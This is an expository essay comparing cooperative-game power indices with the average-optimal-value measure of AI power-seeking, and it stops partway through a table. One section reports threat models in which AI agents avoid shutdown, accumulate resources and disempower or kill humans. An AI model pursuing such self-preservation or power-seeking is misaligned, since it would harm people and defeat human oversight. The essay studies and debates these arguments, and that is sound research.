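# Power Indices from Cooperative Game Theory as Relative Measures of Power, Compared with Average Optimal Value

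## Two ways to measure power

A power index is a number that game theorists assign to each member of a voting body to measure how much that member's vote counts towards the outcome. The two best-known indices, Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf, are based on how often a member casts the deciding vote. Researchers who study whether AI systems would seek power mostly use average optimal value instead, which is the value an agent could attain on average over many possible goals. Both approaches measure something people ordinarily call power, but they sometimes give different results.

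Suppose an AI system and a warehouse manager each have ten options for influencing how the warehouse runs. The system then gains ninety more, while the manager keeps her ten. Her power hasn't changed if we measure it by the number of options she has, but if we measure it by her share of all the options, it has fallen from 10/(10 + 10), or one half, to 10/(10 + 100), or one eleventh.

If power is the ability to settle a decision, the option counts are not enough to tell whether she has lost any. Suppose one of her ten options is to refuse a delivery contract, and every contract used to need her signature. If one of the system's ninety new options is to conclude contracts without her, she can still refuse, but her refusal no longer stops anything. If none of them involves contracts, her refusal matters as much as before. Both literatures use better measures than option counts, but those measures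 can diverge in much the same way.

### Committees, quotas and vetoes

The voting approach models a set of *players* and one yes-or-no decision. Any group of players is a *coalition*, and a *simple game* is a list of the coalitions that can carry the decision. Those coalitions are *winning* and all others are *losing*. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, described these as games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent", and tabulated all of them with four or fewer players. *Representation-Compatible Power Indices* (2015) includes in its definition the further condition that adding members never makes a winning coalition lose. The decision is typically a bill or an amendment set against the status quo. The model leaves out third options, abstention, and how much anybody cares about the outcome.

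Many voting rules give players different numbers of votes. These rules are usually written as [q; w₁, …, wₙ], where q is the quota and the w's are the players' weights. A coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least q. Shareholder meetings work this way, and so do parliaments, with parties as the players, as long as all members vote with their party.

Take a committee of three, Ann with 3 votes, Ben with 2 and Cleo with 1, and change only the quota:

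| Rule | Winning coalitions (votes) | Veto players | Dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4; 3, 2, 1] | Ann and Ben (5); Ann and Cleo (4); all three (6) | Ann | none |
| [5; 3, 2, 1] | Ann and Ben (5); all three (6) | Ann, Ben | Cleo |
| [6; 3, 2, 1] | all three (6) | Ann, Ben, Cleo | none |

A *veto player* belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes without her. A player is *pivotal* when her joining turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and the indices are based on this idea. A *dummy* is a player who is never pivotal. Equivalently, she belongs to no *minimal* winning coalition, meaning a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. If Cleo is ever pivotal, one can remove unneeded members from the coalition she made winning until it is minimal, and she will still be in it because it would lose without her.

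A player with a veto can block any motion but may not be able to pass one alone. Ann is in this position under all three rules. A player who can do both is a *dictator*, which *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) defines as a player who alone forms the only minimal winning coalition, so that everyone else is a dummy. Ann would be a dictator under [4; 4, 2, 1], because her four votes meet the quota and the other two players have only three between them.

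The table also shows why power should not be inferred directly from the weights, as *A geometric and combinatorial view of weighted voting* (2011) warns. At a quota of 4, Ben has twice as many votes as Cleo but the same role, because either can win with Ann but not without her. The rule [3; 2, 1, 1] produces the same winning coalitions. So does [8; 6, 4, 2], because multiplying the quota and all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which coalitions win. At a quota of 5, Cleo holds a sixth of the votes but cannot affect the outcome.

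A voting rule can be equivalent to a weighted vote even if it doesn't mention weights. *Characterization of threshold functions* (2016) uses the United Nations Security Council as an example. A resolution there needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can defeat it by voting no. If we ignore abstentions, this is the same as giving each permanent member 7 votes and each of the other ten members 1, with a quota of 39, which is written [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The five permanent members and four others have 5 × 7 + 4 = 39 votes and win, but with only three others they have 38 and lose. If one permanent member votes no, all the other members together have 4 × 7 + 10 = 38 votes, which also loses.

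Other rules cannot be represented by weights. Suppose a legislature has two chambers of three members, D, E, F in one and G, H, I in the other, and a bill needs two votes in each chamber. The coalitions DEGH and EFHI both win, so their weights would together come to at least twice the quota. DEFH and EGHI both lose, because each has only one member in one of the chambers, so their weights would together come to less than twice the quota. But the two pairs contain the same people, with E and H appearing twice in each pair, so the two totals would have to be equal, which is a contradiction. This is why the theory takes the list of winning coalitions as basic. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices need only that list and do not depend on what the players want.

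### Agents, rewards and optimal value

In AI, the standard model of an agent includes its goal from the start. This model, the *Markov decision process*, describes one agent acting in an environment with a set of *states*. In each state the agent picks an *action*, which leads, with certainty or with some probability, to the next state. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state.

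To compare policies, one adds up the rewards each collects over time. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, its value is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest value that any policy can achieve from there, so it doesn't depend on what the agent actually does.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its theory of power-seeking with an environment of eight states. From a starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state in which it is shut down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two inner states, and the agent cannot move between rooms. Suppose γ is 1/2, and one inner state on the right carries a reward of 1 while every other state carries 0. The best policy is to go right, move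 to that state and stay there, for a value of 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. If the shutdown state carries the reward instead, the best policy is to shut down immediately, for a value of 0 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1.

Being switched off is ideal for some goals, but such goals are unusual in this environment. Eight goals reward exactly one state each. An agent in the shutdown state satisfies one of these and never collects any reward on the other seven, while an agent in the starting state can collect some reward on any of the eight. In that sense, an agent with an unknown goal is better placed at the start than in shutdown. Turner and colleagues turn this into a measure called POWER by averaging optimal value over a distribution of reward functions.

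*Instrumental convergence* is the broader idea that some things are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different goals will have reason to want them. For example, an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goals, and money helps with nearly anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and lists self-preservation, resources and information among the usual candidates. Most of these can be counted as kinds of power.

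Researchers disagree about how much this predicts. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent, but thinks it may predict little about behaviour when the available options cannot be ranked by power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. His objection bears on whether AI systems will seek power, but does not address what happens to everyone else if they get it.

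### Power to and power over

Philosophers and political scientists have long distinguished *power to* from *power over*. *Power to* is an agent's ability to bring something about. *Power over* is a relation in which one agent can get another to do something or prevail against the other's resistance. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) notes that Thomas Hobbes defined power in both ways. In 1651 he defined it as a person's "means, to obtain some future apparent Good". In 1640 he had defined it as only the excess of one person's power above another's, since equal opposing powers cancel out.

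In the warehouse example, the manager has as much power as before under the later formula, provided her ten options still get her what they used to. Under the earlier formula, the system's excess over her has risen from 10 − 10 = 0 to 100 − 10 = 90.

Some theorists treat power over as one kind of power to, namely the ability to impose one's will on others, while others think the two are different concepts. Pansardi (2012) argues in *Power to and power over* that power to already involves social relations, which makes the two notions aspects of a single concept. Morriss replies in *A response to Pamela Pansardi* that people's dependence on one another is a substantive fact and does not change the concept of power as an ability. One can probably measure power without settling this dispute. A measure of ability may or may not take account of what other people can do, and this difference is what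 matters for measurement.

POWER is a measure of "power to". It relates one agent to the goals that agent might have, and any other people are part of the environment. The voting indices are harder to classify. The ability to pass a motion looks like "power to", since passing it is an outcome, but Ann's ability depends on Ben and Cleo. Abizadeh's analysis of social power fits her case rather well. He takes social power to be the capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. At a quota of 4, Ann can pass a motion with Ben's assistance and despite Cleo's resistance. This does not give her "power over" Ben, since nothing in the rule lets her make him vote yes.

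*Commoning the governance*, a review of research on shared resources, describes power over as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one party gains, another loses. Power to does not have to be zero-sum. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza together. They all like the same toppings, and all are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would go along. Each of them can then bring about any order at all, so in his sense they all have absolute power at once. This depends on their deference. When people want different things and will not give way, Tarsney thinks, power must be at least partly *rivalrous*, meaning that one person can get her way only if another is unable to stop her.

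*Feminist Perspectives on Power* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) gives one explanation for why people disagree about what power is: the conception to use depends on its purpose. For AI risk, that purpose is fairly specific.

### From an AI system's gain to a human loss

Thorstad sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument that AI power-seeking is dangerous. On this argument, it will be possible by 2070 to build powerful AI agents, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Aligned agents, roughly those whose goals are acceptable to humans, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans, and this will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe.

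The premise about seeking power concerns power *over humans*, while the formal results concern a single agent's power *to* achieve its goals, so connecting them takes an extra step. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when an agent gives nearly full weight to the distant future, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. Thorstad replies that their notion of power cannot support a conclusion about human disempowerment without more information about the agent's goals. An agent better able to achieve its goals may be better able to benefit humanity or save the whales, if those are its goals.

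Thorstad's reply seems right about what the agent would do with its power, but how the agent's having that power affects people, even if it does nothing objectionable with it, is a separate question. The conclusion about human loss requires a measure under which an AI system's gain can lower the humans' figure, and a reason to think the drop is a loss people should care about. A measure that gives each party a share of a fixed total meets the first requirement by definition, so the argument then depends entirely on the second. Under a measure of what each party can achieve for itself, the human loss has to be shown case by case.

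Only some versions of the danger depend on this choice. Tarsney describes three ways in which a superhuman agent's pursuit of power might end in catastrophe. The agent might achieve final goals that are terrible for humans, such as turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips. It might seize power by terrible means, killing or enslaving people so that they cannot threaten it later. Or its success might disempower humanity, which might be catastrophic in itself. People who die in either of the first two ways lose their options, their share and their votes, so they lose power by every reasonable measure. In the third case, an AI system might attack nobody and remove none of anyone's options, and whether humans have lost power then depends on how one measures it.

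## How the indices count pivotal votes

Suppose Ann now has 50 votes, Ben 49 and Cleo 1, and a motion needs 51 to pass. This rule, [51; 50, 49, 1], has the same winning coalitions as [4; 3, 2, 1]: Ann with Ben, Ann with Cleo, and all three.

Ben has 49 times as many votes as Cleo, but their roles are again the same, so every index below gives them equal power. The indices differ on Ann's power relative to theirs, because each counts pivotal votes differently.

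### Orderings: the Shapley–Shubik index

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik warn that a voting system can have a hidden bias that its designers neither intended nor suspected. They wanted a way to check a legislature's design before anyone used it. They ask how one could predict how well a proposed system would protect minorities, or work out the net effect of representing people both by state and by population, as the US Congress does.

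Shapley and Shubik explained their index with a story, which Straffin (1988) quotes in *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*. Everyone in a group is willing to vote for a bill, and they vote one after another. The bill passes as soon as it has enough votes, and the member who cast the deciding vote gets the credit. If the order is random, a member's power is her chance of getting the credit. Shapley and Shubik knew that real ballots don't work like this. They suggested that the order could represent enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first, so that the pivotal member is the least enthusiastic person whose support the bill needs.

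Three players can vote in six orders:

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal player |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cleo | 50, 99, 100 | Ben |
| Ann, Cleo, Ben | 50, 51, 100 | Cleo |
| Ben, Ann, Cleo | 49, 99, 100 | Ann |
| Ben, Cleo, Ann | 49, 50, 100 | Ann |
| Cleo, Ann, Ben | 1, 51, 100 | Ann |
| Cleo, Ben, Ann | 1, 50, 100 | Ann |

Ann is pivotal in four of the six orders, so her Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3. Ben and Cleo have 1/6 each. The values always sum to 1, because every order has exactly one pivotal player.

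Listing the orders soon becomes impractical. The fifteen members of the Security Council can vote in more than a trillion orders. But a player's being pivotal depends only on who came before her, not on the order in which they came, so one can group the orders by the set S of players who precede her. If there are n players and S has |S| members, those members can line up in |S|! ways, and the n − |S| − 1 players who come after her can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Write v(S) = 1 if S is a winning coalition and v(S) = 0 if it is losing. Player i's index is then

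SSᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The last bracket is 1 when i is pivotal and 0 otherwise. Ann is pivotal after Ben alone, after Cleo alone, and after both. The first two cases contribute 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6 each and the third contributes 2! × 0!/3! = 2/6, which again makes 4/6. Ben is pivotal only after Ann alone, for 1/6.

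Shapley published the formula a year before it was applied to voting, as a value for games in which coalitions earn money. Game theorists commonly read that value as an estimate of what each player can expect to receive. In voting, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003) explain in *A Priori Voting Power*, it becomes a player's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning side divides among its members.

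### Swings: the Banzhaf measure

Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had already proposed a different measure in 1946. The United Nations was new, and he wanted to know how much voting power each nation ought to have in a world assembly. He concluded that a nation's power should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters. In a large national election, the chance that everyone else's votes tie shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of voters. Giving each representative power proportional to the square root offsets this, so citizens of large and small countries have about the same influence on the assembly. Penrose's work went almost unnoticed for decades while other people reinvented parts of it, as Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*.

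The lawyer John Banzhaf came to the same idea in 1965. The US Supreme Court had ruled that each person's vote should be worth as much as any other's, and Banzhaf doubted that legislatures could comply by giving more populous districts more votes. To show how far votes can diverge from power, he counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could alter the outcome by changing his own vote. He rejected Shapley and Shubik's index at the time because he thought it made unreasonable assumptions about how legislatures work.

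A *swing* for a player is a coalition that loses without her and would win if she joined. With n players, the others can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions, counting the empty one, and the *absolute Banzhaf measure* is the fraction of these that are swings:

βᵢ = (number of swings for i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

If every other player votes yes or no by flipping a fair coin, all coalitions of those players are equally likely, so βᵢ is the probability that i is pivotal.

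Besides Ann, the yes-voters can be nobody, Ben, Cleo, or both. Ann is pivotal in all but the first case, so her value is 3/4. Besides Ben, the yes-voters can be nobody, Ann, Cleo, or both. Ben is pivotal only if Ann votes yes and Cleo votes no, since Ann and Cleo can win without him. His value is 1/4, and so is Cleo's.

These three numbers sum to 5/4. Dividing each by 5/4 gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, which is 3/5 for Ann and 1/5 each for Ben and Cleo. Felsenthal and Machover attribute this step to Banzhaf's followers and regard much of its use as a mistake.

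Penrose himself started from success, or how often a player ends up on the winning side. Three players flipping coins can vote in eight ways. A motion can't pass without Ann, so she prevails in the three cases where it passes and the four where she votes no, or 7/8 of the time. Ben prevails in the two cases where he and Ann both vote yes and in three of the four where he votes no, or 5/8 of the time. But a dummy would also prevail half the time by luck, so Penrose took only the excess over one half and, in his later work, doubled it. For a player who succeeds with probability r, Penrose's later measure is 2r − 1. This is 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4 for Ann and 2 × 5/8 − 1 = 1/4 for Ben, which are their absolute Banzhaf values. Penrose noticed that the two quantities always agree under coin-flip voting.

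The absolute Banzhaf value can also be read as the price of a vote. Felsenthal and Machover imagine an outsider who gains £1 million if a motion passes, loses £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. Under [51; 50, 49, 1], a motion passes in three of the eight cases, so the outsider's expected payoff is 3/8 − 5/8 = −1/4, a loss of £250,000. If Ann sells the outsider her vote, the motion passes unless both others oppose it. The expected payoff rises to 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, or £500,000, so her vote is worth up to £750,000. If Ben sells his vote instead, the motion passes whenever Ann supports it. The expected payoff rises to zero, so his vote is worth up to £250,000. In millions of pounds, these amounts are Ann's and Ben's absolute Banzhaf values, 3/4 and 1/4.

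Penrose and Banzhaf both combined two abilities that the sociologist James Coleman separated in 1971. Coleman's *power to prevent action* is the probability that a player is pivotal given that the motion passes, and his *power to initiate action* is the probability that she is pivotal given that it fails. Ann's yes is necessary in all three cases in which a motion passes, so her power to prevent is 1, as it is for any veto player. In three of the five cases in which a motion fails, changing her vote to yes would make it pass, so her power to initiate is 3/5. Ben has 1/3 and 1/5. Normalising either of Coleman's measures yields the normalised Banzhaf index again. For prevention, 1, 1/3 and 1/3 sum to 5/3, and dividing by that gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The result no longer shows that Ann can block everything and that Ben can block some things.

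### What the Shapley–Shubik axioms require

The stories about queues and coins motivate the two measures but do not prove that either is right. Theorists have therefore also written down conditions, or *axioms*, that any measure of power should satisfy, and looked for the measures that satisfy them. Pradeep Dubey showed in 1975 that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four of the following axioms. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, restates them and gives examples of measures that break just one, which help show what each axiom contributes.

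*Efficiency* requires the players' values to sum to 1 under every voting rule. It assumes that the total amount of power is the same however a committee makes its decisions. Halving every Shapley–Shubik value violates this condition but none of the others.

*Symmetry*, which Abe calls equal treatment, requires two players to have equal values if swapping one for the other never turns a winning coalition into a losing one or the reverse. A player's value therefore depends only on her place in the list of winning coalitions, which is why Ben's 48 extra votes do not raise his value. A rule that fixed a single voting order and gave half the credit to the pivotal player in that order and half to the pivotal player in its reverse would violate symmetry, because the choice of order would favour some players over others in the same position.

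The *null player* axiom requires a dummy, a player whose vote never changes the outcome, to have a value of 0. Membership and the luck of liking every decision therefore don't count as power. Giving each of n players a value of 1/n satisfies the other conditions but not this one.

*Transfer* takes more explaining. Take two voting rules, v and w, for the same players. Let v ∨ w be the rule under which a coalition wins if it wins under v or under w, and v ∧ w the rule under which it has to win under both. If φ stands for the list of the players' values, the axiom requires

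φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) = φ(v) + φ(w).

An equivalent version is easier to judge. If a reform turns some losing coalitions into winning ones, the change in each player's power must depend only on which coalitions those are, not on the rest of the original rule.

These axioms are enough to find the values for [51; 50, 49, 1] without counting a single ordering. Let v be the rule under which a motion needs both Ann and Ben, while Cleo is a dummy. Cleo gets 0 by the null player axiom, and Ann and Ben get 1/2 each by symmetry and efficiency. Let w be the rule under which a motion needs both Ann and Cleo, so that the values are 1/2 for Ann, 0 for Ben and 1/2 for Cleo. A coalition wins under v or w if it contains Ann and at least one of the others, which is exactly what [51; 50, 49, 1] requires. It wins under both only if it contains all three, and under that unanimity rule each player gets 1/3. Transfer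 then gives, in the order Ann, Ben, Cleo,

(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

The same method works for any simple game, because every simple game is a combination of rules that each require a particular group to agree. The first three axioms settle the values for those rules, but not much else. One of Abe's examples is a measure that gives all players equal values in games of the same form as this one and in their mirror images, and otherwise follows Shapley–Shubik. With three players, it would give Ann, Ben and Cleo 1/3 each. This measure satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, even though equal values look absurd given Ann's veto, and only transfer excludes it.

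Shapley and Shubik originally claimed that any scheme for assigning power other than theirs "leads to logical inconsistency". Their argument relied on adding games together, as one can with games about money. But adding two voting rules doesn't produce a voting rule, since a coalition that wins under both would have a value of 2 instead of 1. Dubey's transfer axiom repaired the proof, but Felsenthal and Machover do not find it compelling as a condition on voting power.

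Malawski offers a version that is easier to picture. When a single losing coalition becomes winning and nothing else changes, all its members must gain equally and all outsiders must lose equally. If the three players start from unanimity, each has a Shapley–Shubik value of 1/3. If Ann and Ben can then win as a pair, the values become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so Ann and Ben gain 1/6 each and Cleo loses 1/3. If Ann and Cleo can now win as a pair too, those two gain 1/6 each and Ben loses 1/3, which brings the values to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Malawski proves that Shapley–Shubik is the only power index with this property. The result presumably depends on the values summing to 1, because the absolute Banzhaf measure also satisfies the condition. Its values go from 1/4 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the first step, and to 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 in the second. Each time, the two members of the new winning coalition gain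 1/4 each and the outsider loses 1/4, so the total rises.

Efficiency is the axiom that bears most directly on whether one agent's gain must be another's loss. Abe treats it as a normalisation requirement, but also reports a result by Einy and Haimanko (2011) that suggests it is more than that. They replaced efficiency with the *gain-loss property*, which requires that whenever one player's power increases, some other player's decreases. If a dictator must also have a value of exactly 1, Shapley–Shubik is still the only index that qualifies. One can therefore arrive at this index by assuming that power is always rivalrous, without assuming that its total is fixed. The absolute Banzhaf measure violates the gain-loss property. When three equal voters switch from unanimity to simple majority, each voter's power rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

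Every voting rule has a *dual*, in which the winning coalitions are the ones that could block a motion under the original rule. Under [51; 50, 49, 1], Ann can block alone, and Ben and Cleo can block together because Ann cannot win without one of them. *Self-duality* requires a player to have the same power under a rule and its dual. Shapley–Shubik satisfies this, and Abe proves that if self-duality is assumed, transfer needs to be assumed only for rules without veto players. The absolute Banzhaf measure is also self-dual. In the dual, Ann is pivotal unless Ben and Cleo have both joined already, which is again three cases out of four. Anyone who thinks, as Coleman did, that blocking and passing motions are separate kinds of power has a reason to reject self-duality and both indices with it.

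### What replaces efficiency for Banzhaf

The absolute Banzhaf measure satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and transfer, as *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) notes. So the calculation for Ann, Ben and Cleo carries over almost unchanged:

(1/2, 1/2, 0) + (1/2, 0, 1/2) − (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) = (3/4, 1/4, 1/4).

The only new number is a player's value under unanimity. Each of the three players is pivotal only if both of the others vote yes, which happens in one case out of four, so the value is 1/4. The player's Shapley–Shubik value is 1/3. This gap accounts for all of the difference between 2/3 and 3/4 for Ann.

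Normalising the Banzhaf index makes it efficient, but it then no longer satisfies transfer. The normalised index agrees with Shapley–Shubik on all three of the simpler rules. If it satisfied the axiom, it would also have to give Ann 2/3 under [51; 50, 49, 1], but it gives her 3/5.

Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, derive the absolute measure from axioms that require the values to sum to the number of swings in the whole game divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, instead of to 1. In the example, Ann has three swings and the others have one each, so the total is 5/4. On this view, the amount of power in a committee is the opportunity its rule gives members to change outcomes, which varies from rule to rule. But the axiom comes close to assuming what it is supposed to support, because someone who doubts that swings should be counted at all has little reason to accept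 that the total should be a count of swings.

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, replaced it with the condition that when two players merge and act as one, the merged player's power must equal the sum of their separate powers. If Ben and Cleo merge, their bloc has 50 votes and Ann has 50. Neither can reach 51 alone, so each has a value of 1/2, which equals Ben and Cleo's earlier total of 1/4 + 1/4. If Ann and Ben merge, they become a dictator with 99 votes and a value of 1, which equals their earlier total of 3/4 + 1/4. Under Shapley–Shubik, merging raises Ben and Cleo's combined value from 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 to 1/2, and Ann loses the difference.

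The property holds in general, and the proof is short. Take any coalition S that contains neither of two players i and j. There are four places to look for their swings: i may join S, or S with j already in it, and j may join S, or S with i already in it. Adding these up gives

[v(S∪{i}) − v(S)] + [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{j})] + [v(S∪{j}) − v(S)] + [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i})] = 2 × [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S)].

The right-hand side is 2 if the merged player has a swing at S and 0 otherwise, so the two separate players together have exactly twice as many swings as the merged player. The merger also leaves one fewer player, which halves the number of coalitions the others can form, from 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻². The merged player's ratio of swings to coalitions therefore equals the sum of the two separate players' ratios.

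The Banzhaf value of a bloc of three players need not equal the sum of its members' values. Felsenthal and Machover give an example from the European Council of Ministers of 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12. The absolute values were 5/16 for France, 5/16 for Germany and 3/16 for Belgium, which sum to 13/16, but a bloc of these three would have had 12/16. The figures differ because a merger between two players can change the value of a third. If France and Germany merge into a player with eight votes, its value is 5/16 + 5/16 = 10/16, as Lehrer's condition requires. But Belgium is now pivotal only if the others voting yes have 10 or 11 votes. They have 10 when the Franco-German bloc and the Netherlands vote yes, and 11 when Luxembourg joins them. These are two of the sixteen coalitions that the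 other four players can form, so Belgium's value drops to 2/16. Adding this to 10/16 gives 12/16 for the bloc of three.

*The axiom of equivalence to individual power and the Banzhaf index* shows that a weaker condition than Lehrer's is enough. It requires the combined power of any two players to equal the power of some single player in some game, without specifying which player or game. The Banzhaf index is again the only index that satisfies this condition together with transfer and a few standard conditions. Laruelle and Valenciano (2001), in *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited*, also characterise the two indices using sets of axioms that differ in only one axiom.

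### Two models of the other voters

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, makes the two measures comparable by treating both as probabilities. He supposes that each player i votes yes with some probability pᵢ that is not known in advance. He then asks how likely a given player's vote is to decide the outcome under two assumptions about how the pᵢ are chosen.

Under *independence*, each pᵢ is a separate random draw from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Averaged over these draws, the players vote as if each flipped a fair coin. A player's probability of being pivotal is then her absolute Banzhaf value.

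Under *homogeneity*, there is a single draw p, and every player votes yes with that same probability. One might think of p as how attractive the proposal is to members in general. With p fixed, Ann is pivotal unless both of the others vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². Ben is pivotal if Ann votes yes and Cleo votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). Averaging over all values of p gives

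Ann: ∫₀¹ [1 − (1 − p)²] dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

Ben: ∫₀¹ p(1 − p) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

These are the Shapley–Shubik values. The same holds in general, because averaging p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−|S|−1) over p gives |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the weight of the coalition S in the formula.

A shared p makes voters more likely to agree. If Ben and Cleo flip independent coins, they vote the same way half the time, but with a common p they do so with probability ∫₀¹ [p² + (1 − p)²] dp = 2/3. Banzhaf treats all coalitions of the other players as equally likely, while Shapley–Shubik treats all *sizes* of coalition as equally likely, and all coalitions of the same size as equally likely. Under Shapley–Shubik, the number of people other than Ann who vote yes is therefore 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each, and she is pivotal in the last two cases.

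This makes the choice between the measures seem to depend on whether voters' opinions are correlated. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) uses both models in this way to characterise the indices. Felsenthal and Machover object that homogeneity makes voters behave like identical clones, and that this is already an assumption about the people, not only about the rule. How well fair coins describe real voters is a separate question that is also contested.

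The indices differ in what "pivotal" means as well as in how votes are correlated. In a *roll call*, the players vote yes or no aloud in a random order, and the pivotal player is the one whose vote settles the result, whether as a pass or as a defeat. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, prove that a player's chance of being pivotal equals the Shapley value if and only if votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of any pattern of votes depends only on how many of them are yes. Independent fair coin flips are exchangeable, so coin-flip voters can yield either measure. The probability that a player could reverse the result by changing only her own vote is the Banzhaf measure, and the probability that her vote settles the result in a roll call is the Shapley–Shubik index.

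Suppose exactly one of Ann, Ben and Cleo votes yes. If it is Ann, the motion fails only once both Ben and Cleo have voted no, so whichever of them votes later is pivotal. If it is Ben or Cleo, Ann's no vote defeats the motion, so she is pivotal. If each of the three is equally likely to be the lone yes vote, Ann is pivotal in 2/3 of cases and the others in 1/6 each. When Ann is the lone yes vote, either Ben or Cleo could reverse the result by voting yes, so Banzhaf's method counts both as pivotal, whereas a roll call has only one pivotal player.

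### Indices that reward members of winning coalitions

Three further indices start from the winning coalitions and measure what members get from them. A member of a winning coalition is *critical* if the coalition would lose without her. Each swing corresponds to one critical member in one winning coalition, so Banzhaf's count amounts to giving a voter one point for each winning coalition in which she is critical.

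The *Deegan–Packel index* (1978) looks only at minimal winning coalitions, those in which everyone is critical. Its inventors assumed that only such coalitions form, that all of them are equally likely, and that the members of whichever one forms divide the spoils equally. The reason for leaving out larger coalitions is that members who aren't needed would take a share of the spoils, so the others would throw them out. If M is the set of minimal winning coalitions and |M| is their number, player i's index is

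DPᵢ = (1/|M|) × Σ 1/|S|, summed over the coalitions S in M that contain i.

Ann, Ben and Cleo have two minimal winning coalitions, Ann with Ben and Ann with Cleo. Ann gets half the spoils in both, so her index is 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. Ben and Cleo each get half the spoils in only one, so each has an index of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover find no convincing argument for the assumption that all minimal winning coalitions are equally likely. Packel and Deegan (1980) dropped this assumption in *An axiomated family of power indices for simple n-person games* and let the probabilities vary, which turns the index into a family of indices.

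The *Johnston index*, also from 1978, came out of an argument about European institutions. Michael Laver criticised the geographer R. J. Johnston for using the normalised Banzhaf index, which gives a party a full point whenever it could destroy a coalition, no matter how many others could destroy it too. Laver thought those parties should share the point. Johnston agreed, so for each winning coalition with at least one critical member, he divided one point equally among the critical members, then scaled the totals to sum to 1. In the coalition of Ann and Ben, both are critical and get 1/2 each, as do Ann and Cleo in their coalition. In the coalition of all three, only Ann is critical, since either of the others could leave without making it lose, so she gets the whole point. The scores are 2, 1/2 and 1/2, and dividing by 3 gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

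Manfred Holler's *public good index* (1982) also uses only minimal winning coalitions, but treats what they win as something that all members enjoy in full, like a new road, so that there is nothing to divide. Each member gets a whole point for each minimal winning coalition she belongs to. If Mᵢ is the set of those containing player i, then

Hᵢ = |Mᵢ| / Σⱼ |Mⱼ|.

Ann belongs to two and the others to one each, so the values are 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4. In 1788 Luther Martin, a former delegate to the convention that drafted the US Constitution, published a pamphlet on whether large states would dominate the House of Representatives. Felsenthal and Machover think the measure implicit in his argument is closest to Holler's.

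| Measure | Ann (50) | Ben (49) | Cleo (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Absolute Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Deegan–Packel | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Johnston | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Holler (public good) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Some of the matches in this table are accidents of a small example. Deegan–Packel and Holler coincide because both minimal winning coalitions have two members, so dividing by size makes no difference. A committee of five separates all the indices. Let Dora have 35 votes, Emil 20, and Finn, Gita and Hal 15 each, with a quota of 51. The winning coalitions are:

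| Winning coalition | How many | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
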